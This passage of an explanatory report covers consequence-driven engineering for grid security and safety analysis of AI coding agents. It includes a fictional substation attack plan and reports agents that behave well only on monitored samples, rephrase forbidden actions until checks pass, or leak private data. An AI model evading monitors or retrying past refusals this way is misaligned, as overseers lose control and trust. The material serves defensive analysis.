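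| Area | 3 | Under 300 MW of customer demand lost | 301 to 1,500 MW | Over 1,500 MW |
| Duration | 3 | Under 1 day | 1 to 5 days | 5 days or more |
| Attack breadth | 3 | The company can recover with what it has at hand | Recovery takes extra people or time | Many parts affected, and nobody knows how long recovery will take |
| System integrity | 2 | The company can restore the system and trust it | It knows how, but lacks the resources to restore confidence | It can restore the system but can't trust it |
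| Safety | 2 | Some risk, on site only | Definite risk beyond the fence | Risk that may include one or more deaths |
| Cost | 1 | Significant but affordable | Takes years to recover from | Possible bankruptcy |

An event with no real effect on a criterion scores 0 there. Area and duration also have separate limits for lost generation, so the loss of a generator counts as high on duration only after a month. The formula is:

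score = (3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost) ÷ 70 × 100

The divisor is 70 because the weights add up to 14, and an event that scored 5 on everything would get 14 × 5 = 70 points.

Freeman and colleagues apply the formula to an accident that involved no attacker. While engineers were bringing a new power plant into service, a power interruption knocked out its control system. Neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started. The steam turbine ran down without lubricating oil, which badly damaged its bearings, rotor, seals and blades. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost another $30 million in income.

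The team gave area a 1, because the utility could supply its customers by other means, and duration a 5, because it believed that recovery took more than a month. Breadth got a 3, since the same failure could affect other systems and other plants. Integrity also got a 3, because managers would have to treat the control system as compromised until someone had examined it. Safety got a 1 for the risk to people on site, and cost got a 3. The total is:

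3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38

Dividing 38 by 70 gives 54%, a score that is only useful for comparing the accident with other events on the same company's list. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't mean that the accident was about half as bad as the worst one imaginable. The team keeps the events with the highest scores, sometimes by setting a threshold in advance, and takes them to the company's executives, who have to agree with the list and commit time and money before the next phase begins.

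### How far to trust the score

CCE also produces a severity score, by much the same means as the methods it is supposed to improve on. Team members pick low, medium or high, turn the words into numbers, and multiply by weights that somebody chose. The formula counts a medium outage as three times as bad as a low one, though nothing shows that it is. Unlike CVSS, CCE scores an outcome at one company instead of a flaw in a product.

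The example weights can give odd results. An event that kills several people and has no other effect gets 10 points, or 14%. One that only bankrupts the company gets 7%. Few disasters have only one kind of effect, but a hypothetical explosion that kills two workers, rates medium on cost like the turbine accident, and rates low on everything else still gets only 24 points, or 34%, well below the broken turbine.

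The laboratory tells companies to change the weights, and suggests that a company mainly concerned with safety give safety a weight of 3. That still ranks the turbine (52%) above the explosion (39%). If the company also cuts every other weight to 1, the explosion ranks first, with 55% to the turbine's 45%. Changing the weights can't separate one death from a hundred, because both get the top safety rating, as they do in CVSS.

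Experts from the electricity industry chose these criteria, mostly with the aim of keeping the power on. A company that can't accept a death can still say so in its boundary condition. The executives also see the list before anyone acts on it.

Missing information can also change a score. When the team can't answer for one criterion, it drops that criterion and divides by the smaller maximum. Freeman and colleagues show that dropping breadth, integrity or cost leaves the turbine accident at 53% or 54%. But they also allow a team to drop duration, which would give 42% (23 of 55 points), or area, which would give 64%. They caution that a score becomes less valid when criteria are missing.

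Team members will disagree about scores, as CVSS analysts do. CCE has them discuss the outliers and write down their reasons, which is easier for a few people in a room than for analysts scattered around the world. If all the events score similarly, the team may redefine or reweight the criteria. This is practical, but the written reasons matter because a team could also adjust the weights until the event it already worried about most came first.

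Sometimes the weights make no difference. In the laboratory's training case, an invented country called Baltavia wants to sell electricity to western Europe. Its power company can't accept an outage of six hours or more at any of the three substations that connect it to those buyers. The team uses only three criteria, breadth (weighted 1), duration (3) and integrity (2), for a maximum of 30 points.

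| What the attacker does to one substation | Breadth | Duration | Integrity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens its circuit breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cuts its communications, so that a crew has to investigate | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Opens its breakers and disables the control centre's servers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Sabotages its backup batteries, then opens its breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

Each event scores at least as high as the one above it on every criterion, so changing the weights can't reverse their order. Neither can changing the numbers assigned to low, medium and high, as long as they increase from low to high. A team can check for this before debating weights. The explosion and the turbine are harder to rank because each is worse than the other on some criteria. Their order depends on the weights, so the executives would do better to compare the events directly than to compare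 their totals.

### Phase 2: mapping the systems behind an outcome

Baltavia's worst event depends on the batteries that power the substation's controls, its communications and the machinery that operates its breakers and switches. Once drained, the batteries can take 24 hours to recharge. An attacker could change the battery controller's settings so that it charges them poorly while showing operators nothing unusual, and then open the breakers. The company could not then operate the substation remotely.

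In the second phase, the team draws a simple diagram of such an event. The diagram starts with the equipment that has to fail and works backward to whatever controls it and whatever connects to those controls. The team then collects the details, including wiring diagrams, manuals, access lists, emergency procedures and the names of suppliers and contractors, with the goal of reaching what the laboratory calls "perfect knowledge". For Baltavia, the details range from drawings of the circuit breakers to the model of an engineer's laptop.

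A saboteur would find this collection just as useful, so the team needs a plan to protect it before gathering anything. Harmless facts can be revealing when combined. For example, an attacker who sees a job advertisement asking for experience with Siemens controllers can infer that the company probably has them. Freeman and colleagues accept that collecting everything in one place is dangerous, but they think not collecting it is more dangerous.

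The team also looks for unverified trust, meaning anything the system relies on that nobody checks. In the 2014 Havex campaign, attackers altered update packages for industrial control equipment. Companies that installed the updates as usual also installed the attackers' code, even on machines with no internet connection. The attackers got in through the same process that companies use to fix flaws.

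### Phase 3: planning the attack and finding choke points

Next, the team takes the adversary's perspective and writes a plan for causing the outcome. The team works out what the adversary has to do, where they have to be to do it, and how they would get there. For each device, the plan describes the adversary's route to it, the action they take there, when they take it, and what triggers it.

Idaho National Laboratory starts Baltavia's plan at an engineer's home. The attackers get onto the engineer's Wi-Fi and plant two pieces of malware on a work laptop. When the engineer next connects to work, one piece goes to the battery controller and interferes with the charging. The other goes to an engineering workstation and starts a 12-hour timer. When the timer runs out, the workstation instructs the substation's controller to open the breakers.

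The team also lists everything the attackers would need to learn or obtain beforehand, along with the easiest place to get it. If a manual is on the vendor's public website, the team records that copy rather than the one on the company's file server. The attackers might also buy the same equipment to practise on. The company could use the list to decide where to set tripwires that detect signs of somebody preparing an attack.

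Attackers could reach the same outcome in many other ways. Freeman and colleagues compare the possibilities to a tree, with attackers starting at the tips of the branches and trying to reach the roots. Branches join at choke points, which are steps that many or all of the paths must pass through. Attackers might reach the battery controller through a laptop, a supplier or a bribed employee, but in this plan they always have to change how it charges the batteries. A safeguard at the controller deals with all of those routes, while a better password on the laptop blocks only one.

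Freeman and colleagues tell the team to concentrate on the most plausible routes, and they state that the results are not all-inclusive. A step that looks like a choke point may therefore be one only on the routes the team considered, and an attacker who finds another route will bypass a safeguard placed there. This is a good reason to place safeguards close to the outcome, where there are fewer ways around them.

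### Phase 4: changing the plant

Freeman and colleagues divide safeguards into protections, which make the outcome impossible to cause through computers, and mitigations, which help the company detect, contain or recover from an attack. They want companies to look for protections first. In *Consider the consequences*, Wyman gives a reason to look for them in the physical equipment: the most serious effects of an attack on a control system occur there.

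In the simplest example, a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be unacceptable. The company fits a float switch inside the tank. When the liquid rises too high, the float trips the switch, which cuts power to the pump. The pump would stop even if an attacker controlled every computer on the site and ordered it to keep running. The switch works just as well when the software has a bug or an operator types the wrong number.

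If the float switch only sent a warning to the computer that runs the pump, an attacker who controlled the computer could ignore it. Somebody standing at the tank could still jam the float, so this safeguard only rules out an overflow that someone causes by computer alone. CCE, however, begins by assuming that the adversary has physical access.

Baltavia's substations need more elaborate changes. The laboratory recommends removing remote network access to the battery controller and sending its alarms over dedicated wires or a separate network. Operators would also check the batteries on a fixed schedule with a meter that isn't connected to any network.

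The batteries charge from the substation's own supply, so an attacker who opens the breakers cuts off the charging too. The laboratory also suggests moving at least one of the charger's connections upstream of any switch that the substation's controller can operate.

After these changes, an attacker could still open the breakers but could no longer prolong the outage. Opening the breakers alone scored only 6, because the company could restore service within two hours.

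They also take away some of what the company paid for. It installed the new battery system partly to improve remote control. Without remote access, someone has to drive to the substation to change a setting, and getting a crew to a site takes three hours or more on average.

Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, explains the reasoning in terms of likelihood and consequence. Passwords and access controls lower the likelihood of an attack succeeding, but an attacker who gets past them can do all the damage the system allows. An engineered control limits the damage no matter how likely the attack is. Lampe recommends both, so that the risk stays limited if one fails.

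When a protection is impossible or the company doesn't want it, the company has to rely on mitigations. For Baltavia these include better logging, alarms for unusual network traffic, a rehearsed response plan and mobile generators to replace the failed batteries.

Peterson (2021) wrote *Consequence and INL's CCE* after an interview with Bochman and Freeman about their book, and was disappointed that CCE is not primarily a method for reducing consequences. The Baltavia case gives this complaint some support. Much of its advice is about firewalls, stronger logins and malware scanning, which seems odd in a method that assumes the attacker already has every password, though the laboratory offers many of these measures as second best for a company that doesn't make the engineering changes.

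Part of the disagreement may be about which event to treat as the bad one. If it is an attacker taking over the pump's computer, the float switch reduces the consequence. If it is the overflow, the switch makes that event less likely, and a wall around the tank to catch the spill would reduce the consequence.

The company still has to choose which safeguards to build first. Freeman and colleagues offer no single method, but they suggest preferring protections to mitigations and considering how well each safeguard would work, whether attackers have already used the technique it addresses, and how difficult the attack would be. The last two concern likelihood, so CCE does consider likelihood when ranking safeguards, although it leaves it out when ranking outcomes.

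Every change needs a review of its costs and side effects before anyone builds it, because a new safeguard can create a new risk. For instance, a float switch that sticks could stop a pump the plant needs. The executives make the final decision and may choose to build nothing. Freeman and colleagues accept this as long as the executives know what risk they are taking.

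## Has starting from consequences worked in industry?

Idaho National Laboratory and the companies licensed to sell CCE say it works, and almost all the published accounts of its results come from them. None of these accounts measures whether a company that started from consequences later lost less.

### The first trial

CCE began in 2016 as a $300,000 internal research project. When the laboratory's researchers asked two federal departments for more money, officials encouraged them to try the method on a real company first. They chose Florida Power and Light, which supplies power to more than half of the state's homes and businesses. Oberhaus writes in an article for the laboratory that the team targeted the utility's systems as an adversary would, then identified engineering changes to stop an attack from spreading through the whole network. He calls the trial a success that "fundamentally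 changed" how the utility operated its digital systems, but gives no figures and doesn't describe the changes.

An earlier account, The CyberWire's *A new approach to mission critical systems* (2018), is a little more informative. In it, Andy Bochman of the laboratory discussed a first pilot with a large utility, presumably the same one. When asked how the method was holding up in practice, he answered "So far so good." The utility's engineers had thought of ways to protect an important piece of equipment before the laboratory's staff could lead them to a solution. The engineers may only have needed someone to ask them the right question, so it is unclear how much of the benefit they could have had from a few good meetings.

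Bochman said the real aim was to change how a company's people think, which is hard to check from outside. Bochman's slides for the laboratory's advisers, *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering (CCE)* (2019), list Florida Power and Light and two other electricity companies under "influence and applications", again without results.

The best outside check on the laboratory's claim is an audit for Florida's utility regulator. *Review of Cyber and Physical Security Protections* (Vinson, Hallenstein and colleagues, 2023) examined the utility's security between 2019 and 2022. Its chapter on the company never mentions CCE. According to the audit, the company's managers track measures including patching compliance, the repair of known flaws, and how often staff click on phishing emails. These findings are only weak evidence against the claim, because the auditors were mostly interested in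 compliance with national standards, and a utility has good reason to keep its worst-case attack plans out of a public report. Whatever the trial changed, the company evidently kept fixing flaws, as the laboratory advises.

### The engagements and the gas pipeline

By July 2025, according to Oberhaus, the laboratory had carried out more than 35 "training and security engagements" with major US utilities and defence installations. The program had received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018, and 11 companies had licensed the method. The count of engagements includes training, so we can't tell from it how many organisations went through all four phases. The funding is slightly better evidence that the method works, since officials may have seen confidential results and liked them. But they might equally have kept funding an untested method because it sounded sensible.

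Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure* asked practitioners for success stories. Tony Turner, the founder of Opswright, admitted that little public information exists about success or failure, but took the continuing work in the electricity industry as a sign of success. Ed Suhler of Mission Secure reported success at both existing and planned energy sites. He said CCE also often reveals waste, such as forgotten test devices still plugged in. Both firms hold CCE licences, so they have a commercial interest in saying this.

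The most specific result comes from a large natural gas company that Oberhaus doesn't name. The laboratory and the company wanted to know how an attacker could disrupt gas flow enough to affect electricity production at gas-fired power plants. They analysed thousands of miles of pipeline and digital equipment, and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better protection. Micah Steffensen, who leads the CCE program, said this lets the company focus its security work where it matters most.

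Of these accounts, the pipeline case comes closest to showing that CCE can tell a company where to start, which is the purpose of a ranking. But it shows only how much the list shrank. Any method can produce a short list, and this one is useful only if the stations left off it can't cause the outcome. Engineers could check that without waiting for an attack by simulating the loss of those stations and seeing whether the power plants still get enough gas. Oberhaus doesn't report such a check, or any later change in the company's losses.

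### Applying the method to Ukraine after the event

Idaho National Laboratory describes its training case about Baltavia, *CCE Case Study* (2020), as a work of fiction "broadly inspired by" the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 and December 2016. The case can be mistaken for an analysis of those attacks, but the laboratory says it altered some features of the equipment to support the story.

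Each of Baltavia's four events has a precedent in the 2015 attack. The attackers opened circuit breakers, wiped the hard drives of operators' computers, and loaded altered software onto the devices that connected substations to the control centre. Investigators also found malicious changes to the settings of backup power supplies. The laboratory's writers knew this before they listed the events, and they also designed the substation.

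Ranking the battery attack first and recommending changes that would defeat it shows that the method's four phases fit together and that a team can follow them, but it can't show that a Ukrainian utility in 2014 would have thought of the batteries, ranked them above its other worries, and persuaded its executives to pay for the changes. A fairer test would have companies file dated lists of their unacceptable outcomes, then compare those lists with what attackers do over the next ten years.

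The real attacks were also much milder than the invented one. By the laboratory's account, power was back in less than four hours in 2015. The 2016 attack hit a single transmission substation, and the outage lasted an hour and a quarter. Both outages were shorter than Baltavia's six-hour limit. However, Vinson and colleagues write that some customers lost power for up to six hours in 2015, which would reach the limit. They also count thirty substations switched off, while the laboratory counts about 53 involved. These differences between official accounts make it harder to score even a well-known attack afterwards.

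Manual operation again helped Ukrainian utilities restore power quickly in 2016. Their quick recovery supports the general idea of planning for an attacker who gets in, although they weren't using CCE. The laboratory gave its fictional utility too few field workers to operate many sites manually at once.

Evidence from other attacks is mixed. Vinson and colleagues report that the same group planted malware at a Ukrainian energy firm in 2022. The attackers got in, as CCE assumes they will, but defenders detected the attack in time to prevent a blackout that would have affected about two million people. Detection was enough in this case, although CCE treats it as second best to engineering changes.

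The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern US, is a better example of why to start from outcomes. The attackers compromised the company's billing system but never reached the systems that run the pipeline. The company still shut the pipeline down for six days because it feared the attackers had learned enough to damage it. Nobody would have predicted this from a list of flaws in the pipeline's controllers, but a team that started with "the pipeline stops for a week" and asked what might make managers stop it could have, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

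### Trying to measure the benefit

In July 2024 the laboratory asked researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, how to measure the value of Cyber-Informed Engineering, the broader approach that CCE belongs to. Their review was *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* (Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues, 2024). One of its four authors, Sarah Freeman, also co-wrote the main book on CCE, so the review is sympathetic, which makes its frank account of the lack of data more convincing.

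The first problem is that companies seldom share detailed figures on what an attack cost them. Much of this information is still unavailable, although people expected the growth of cyber insurance to bring more of it out. A fair comparison also needs a second company of similar size in the same industry that didn't adopt the approach and will share its records. Researchers could instead compare one company before and after it adopted the approach, but they would still need to find one willing to share its records.

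The review considers five ways to measure the benefit.

| What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The financial return on one safeguard | It only works for a defined change or a defined attack |
| Smaller losses after an attack | It needs an attack, and a company to compare with |
| Savings from acting before an incident | There is no obvious comparison, and it leaves out benefits other than money |
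| How exposed a system is before and after | Experts don't agree on how to measure exposure |
| How fully a company has adopted the approach | The scale is a draft, and several of its metrics are probably impractical |

For the second option, the ideal case would be a company that suffers a serious attack, records its losses, adopts the approach, and then suffers a similar attack, but nobody can arrange that sequence of events.

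The first option uses a standard formula:

return = (benefit − cost) ÷ cost

The steam turbine that ran down without oil cost its owner $42 million in repairs and lost income. Suppose a $1 million change would have prevented the accident. If the accident were otherwise certain, the return would be (42 − 1) ÷ 1, or 4,100%. If it had a 1% chance of happening over the life of the plant, the expected benefit would be only $0.42 million, an expected loss of 58% of the investment. The company breaks even at a chance of about 2.4%, and it has very little data for judging whether a rare kind of sabotage is more or less likely than that.

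For the third option, the review cites a 2014 healthcare study by Kwon and Johnson. Protecting electronic medical records cost an average of about $1.6 million when organisations did it before an incident, and about $11.3 million when they did it after one. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't favour either ranking, because an organisation that ranks flaws by severity can act early too.

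MITRE's researchers recommend further work on the fifth option. Their draft scale rates a company low (1), medium (3) or high (5) on each of twelve principles. One suggested metric is the number and quality of high-consequence events the company has documented. A company could use the scale to track its progress, but a high score would only show that it applies the method extensively, not that the method works. The review concludes that no existing measure suits every case.

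No published study seems to compare the later losses of companies that rank risks by consequence with those of companies that rank them by severity. Severity scoring lacks this evidence too. Martinuz and Ceravolo were able to test it against a list of flaws that attackers had exploited, but an exploited flaw may cause a large loss or hardly any.

Better records might not settle the question soon. Vinson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no cyberattack on the US grid had caused significant outages, so utilities that had never tried CCE had the same clean record as those that had. Even if all 35 engagements were full projects at different companies, and each company then went five years without a disaster, those 175 combined years of operation would still be statistically consistent with a disaster rate of up to about 1.7% a year per company, or one every 58 years. Because disasters are already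 so rare, that upper limit is too high to show an improvement.

It would also be hard to find a utility that ranks purely by severity. Reliability standards already require US utilities to sort the computer systems behind the main grid into high, medium and low impact. Florida Power and Light identifies its critical transmission sites by what losing each one would do to the grid. The comparison would therefore be between companies that consider consequences to different degrees, some a great deal and others somewhat less.

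### Cost and shorter versions

Idaho National Laboratory tells companies to expect a full engagement to take 9 to 12 months. The company supplies 6 to 12 people, whose combined work amounts to one or two full-time jobs, and the laboratory brings its own team. The teams hold 8 to 12 video calls and about four to six two- or three-day meetings at the company's site. If the whole company team attends, the site meetings alone take 48 to 216 working days of the company's staff time.

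That is much more than the five minutes it takes to score a flaw with CVSS, although the two serve different purposes. A company that spent five minutes adjusting each of 20,000 scores to its own systems would need nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person. It can skip that work by using the published scores as they are, but it has to write its own list of unacceptable outcomes because nobody publishes one.

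The laboratory offers the full engagement to organisations it considers highly critical to national security. Others can take a two-day course and run the process themselves, or hire a licensed firm. Industrial Cyber's practitioners also describe shorter versions. They disagree about what to cut, though neither cuts the last phase, which covers safeguards. Suhler shortens the first phase, because many operators already know what can go wrong and how bad it would be. Turner often sees a "CCE Lite" that keeps the first phase, makes assumptions about the second and third, and goes straight to safeguards.

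Dale Peterson doubts that the full CCE process is worth it for everyone, and calls much of it a "very detailed, but traditional" security assessment. Peterson thinks it will help organisations that are new to securing control systems, or that benefit from a recognised name and documented rigour. For those further along, Peterson prefers a cyber process hazard analysis, a version of the reviews engineers use to find out how a plant could fail dangerously.

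Peterson also offers a two-step alternative:

1. Identify the high-consequence events that a cyberattack could cause.
2. Find a way to reduce the consequence if that attack occurs.

The second step could be a physical safeguard, a faster recovery, an alternative supply or a person in the loop. Peterson says companies would be surprised how many options come up once the right people meet, which fits Bochman's story about the utility's engineers.

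Two steps are probably enough for the overflowing tank, since any engineer who worries about an overflow will soon think of a float switch. Baltavia is harder. A team in a meeting room could easily come up with mobile generators and more field crews and still miss that the substation's batteries charge from a supply the attacker can switch off. The laboratory wrote that weakness into the story, so the case doesn't prove that a full CCE team would find it in a real substation, but a team that had collected the wiring diagrams would at least have the information.

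## How can the method cover an agent that does harm with no attacker?

A CCE team plans an attack as an adversary would. If the team imagines only saboteurs, it could miss an agent that deletes customer records while trying to tidy them up. CCE gives accidents some attention, but two safety methods that also start from losses deal with them more directly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps a team find the harmful actions, and layers of protection analysis estimates how often those actions would get past the safeguards.

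### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part worked as designed, so a search for faulty parts would have found nothing, just as a search for flaws finds nothing in the support agent's database tool.

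An STPA team begins with the losses the people involved could not accept. It then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can control. For example, the engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not which way the wind blows.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. An arrow only means that a command can be sent, so the team doesn't assume that anyone obeys it. For each control action, the team considers four ways it could cause a hazard:

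- nobody gives it when the system needs it
- somebody gives it when it is unsafe
- somebody gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or continues too long

Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits into one of them. A team can still fail to think of some unsafe actions.

Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen and what would prevent it.

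### A coding agent runs a database migration

STPA is best known from fields like aviation, but it doesn't need a physical machine. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), presented at a workshop in March 2026, teaches it with software outages of the kind Google's engineers handle.

Suppose a company lets a coding agent run migrations, which are scripts that change how a database is organised, on its online shop's database. One migration copies customers' addresses into a new table and then deletes the old column.

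The company can't accept permanently losing customer records or leaving customers unable to place orders for a long time. One hazard is that records are missing from both the live database and every usable backup. Another is that the database's layout doesn't match the one the shop's program was written for.

An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent sends commands to a migration tool, and the tool changes the database. The tool's messages go back to the agent, which writes a summary for the engineer. The diagram already shows a weakness, because the engineer learns what happened to the database only from the agent.

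The control action to test is "run the migration on the live database".

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent installs the new shop program but doesn't run the migration it depends on | Orders fail |
| Given when unsafe | The agent runs the migration when there is no usable backup | Any mistake in the script is permanent |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes the old column before copying the addresses | The addresses disappear |
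| Stopped too soon | The agent's session ends when it has copied half the addresses | The shop can't find half its customers' addresses |
| Continued too long | The migration keeps the orders table locked into opening hours | Customers can't place orders |

Each example includes the circumstances, because running migrations is the agent's job and usually harmless. A team planning an attack would probably think of deleting the column, but would be less likely to think of the missing migration, where the harm comes from something the agent didn't do.

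The agent might delete the column too early for many reasons. It might believe it is connected to a test copy, because the tool reports "success" without naming the database. It might have lost track of the instruction to copy the addresses first. According to *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025), an agent with too much information to process can forget earlier instructions, including safety instructions, much as a tired person might. An attacker might also have planted a command in a bug report.

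All of these lead to the same command, so the company can deal with them together. It can have the tool refuse to delete a column from the live database until the addresses are in the new table and a recent backup has passed a restore test. This rule has to be in the tool or the database, because the agent can forget a rule that is only in its instructions.

The team should keep the unsafe actions on its list even if the company already has backups. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, and in the worst case the backups fail too. The drawback is a long list with no order of priority.

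### Applying STPA to tool-using agents

The closest published example to the migration is a hypothetical calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). The agent has tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no one has attacked it and all three tools work.

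The researchers asked what the user and the other people at the meeting would value, and defined a loss for each answer. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value hearing about changes in time. These losses led to two rules: an email must leave out anything private to someone other than its recipient, and the agent must email each attendee once after every change to an event. The second rule covers failing to send an email, which a filter for dangerous emails would not catch.

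Doshi and colleagues want a program outside the agent to check every tool call against such rules. They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system precisely enough for software to search it for rule violations. The search quickly found private data leaking into emails when there were no rules, but found no leaks once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

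The proof covers a simplified model for a limited number of steps and did not involve a real agent. It also depends on correct labels. If nobody marks the appointment as private, the program will let the email through. The researchers propose that tools supply these labels, which seems realistic for a company's own tools but much less realistic for tools from strangers. They also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything.

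### Losing control of an agent

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) studied a simple arrangement in which people control a system that contains an AI. They examined each part and made a table of ways people could lose control, such as the AI acting faster than its supervisors can respond.

They then tried the table on an invented intelligence agency whose agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and adjust the agent when it makes mistakes.

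Some of the failures involve a deceptive agent, such as one that predicts which chats the staff will sample and behaves well only on those. Others need no bad intent from the agent. Staff might miscalculate its error rate, or keep using it despite its errors because they have come to depend on it. The plotters may change their code words while an update waits for testing and approval. In one case, the agent ignores a search term because it would swamp the staff with false alarms, and the staff make things worse by forcing it to use the term.

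Barrett and colleagues report that the table was easy to use and that many of its rows applied. But they invented the agency and didn't compare STPA with another method, so the exercise shows only that STPA can produce plausible failures. They also left out systems with several interacting agents.

Timing is a problem in real companies too. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might supervise its own coding agents. One unsafe action they found is a stop command that arrives after the damage. Even if the monitoring works and the staff make the right decision, a slow alert or approval procedure can make the command useless. They cite a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. A migration can delete a column in seconds, so the company shouldn't count an emergency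 stop as a safeguard for that action.

### A wargame with drones

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has used STPA to look for attacks. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) ran a wargame about a drone swarm that guards the perimeter of a base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent. The defenders used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version.

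Both teams listed the same four losses. The defenders put death and injury first, while the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The defenders also missed one hazard that the attackers found, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The attackers came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated 10 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. An attempt to disguise intruders as friendly forces failed because the defenders used tags to identify their own people. But the drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous, so the attackers could lure one off its route with a distraction. The defenders had no safeguard against that.

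A stray deer could presumably draw the drone away as well. Walsh and colleagues argue that, in general, "accidents and attacks arise from same design flaws", and that one safeguard may therefore prevent both. This is the main reason to use STPA alongside CCE.

The wargame is weaker evidence that STPA finds everything that matters, because the defenders missed more than half of the attacks. No team defended the same drones with a different method, so it is hard to say whether 10 out of 21 is a good result. Leveson reports that STPA has found more causes of accidents than older methods in every comparison, and at lower cost, but Leveson developed the method.

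STPA still takes a lot of work, and some teams now have language models do part of it. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest reasons for each unsafe action, but warn that this can skew which reasons people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analyses. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

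STPA also doesn't prioritize fixes. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their hazards unranked because there is too little public information about AI developers to estimate severity or likelihood. A company could rank its unsafe actions by the losses they lead to, as CCE ranks events, but it needs another method to work out whether its existing safeguards are enough.

### Multiplying the safeguards

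Process hazard analysis is the ordinary safety review in industries such as chemicals. As Rebori-Carretero and colleagues describe it, a team picks an event that could start an accident and works out what would happen with no safeguards. It then lists the existing safeguards, rates the remaining risk as likelihood times impact, and adds safeguards wherever the risk is too high. In the security version, which Peterson prefers to a full CCE for experienced companies, the team also asks whether an adversary could defeat every safeguard on the list.

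Layers of protection analysis puts numbers on the same reasoning:

frequency of the loss = frequency of the trigger × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

Suppose the coding agent wrongly tries to delete live data once a year. An automatic check misses one such command in ten, and a second check misses one in a hundred. The result is:

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 losses a year

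That is one loss in a thousand years. If the company wants no more than one in ten thousand years, it needs another safeguard that fails at most one time in ten.

The trigger rate depends on how much the agent does. An agent that sends 190 commands a week and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make about one mistake a year. A company that runs ten of these agents should expect about ten mistakes a year and a loss every hundred years.

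### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is only correct if the safeguards fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is:

chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has already failed

Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner with lithium-ion batteries. The battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke from a battery malfunction, but the unit that powered this system shut down when the battery malfunctioned, so the system could not clear the smoke.

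If the coding agent's two checks are the same language model with different instructions, they may misread the same commands. In the worst case, the looser check adds no protection because every command that gets past the stricter check also gets past the looser one. Both checks then fail together one time in a hundred, and the company loses data once every hundred years instead of once every thousand.

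Testing the checks separately would not reveal this, because each would still fail at its usual rate. The company has to give both checks the same harmful commands and count how many get past both. Out of 1,000 commands, about one should get through if the checks fail independently, and about ten if their failures overlap completely. Even a good result is weak evidence of how the checks would perform against an attacker, who can write a planted instruction to fool that particular model.

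A human reviewer may be less independent than they seem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, so even a careful reviewer tends to look for what the agent said it did. The same staff may also set the agent's permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds, and under pressure to work faster they can gradually loosen all three together. When the company upgrades the agent's model, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old model.

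Retries are another problem, because the formula counts each trigger once. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may keep rephrasing a forbidden action until it gets past the rule. If a check misses one attempt in ten and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. The company can prevent retries by stopping the task after the first refusal.

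Rebori-Carretero and colleagues add that the chance of a safeguard failing against a cyberattack is hard to calculate and changes as attackers improve. A figure like "once in a thousand years" is therefore much too precise for most agents. The security step in process hazard analysis doesn't require such a figure. If the agent's login can delete both the live database and the backup, a mistaken or malicious agent can delete the backup along with the data it was meant to protect. A backup under a separate login that the agent can't use can still fail, for example because a disk breaks, but a misread instruction won't make it fail at the same time as the checks.

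## How would an organisation work out what its agent can reach, and rank its safeguards?

Following CCE's order of work, the organisation decides which outcomes are unacceptable, traces back from each one to find the ways its agent could cause it, and first builds the safeguards that remove the worst outcomes. CCE's diagrams show equipment like pumps and circuit breakers, so the organisation also needs a way to describe an agent's tools and how they connect, which recent research on agents provides.

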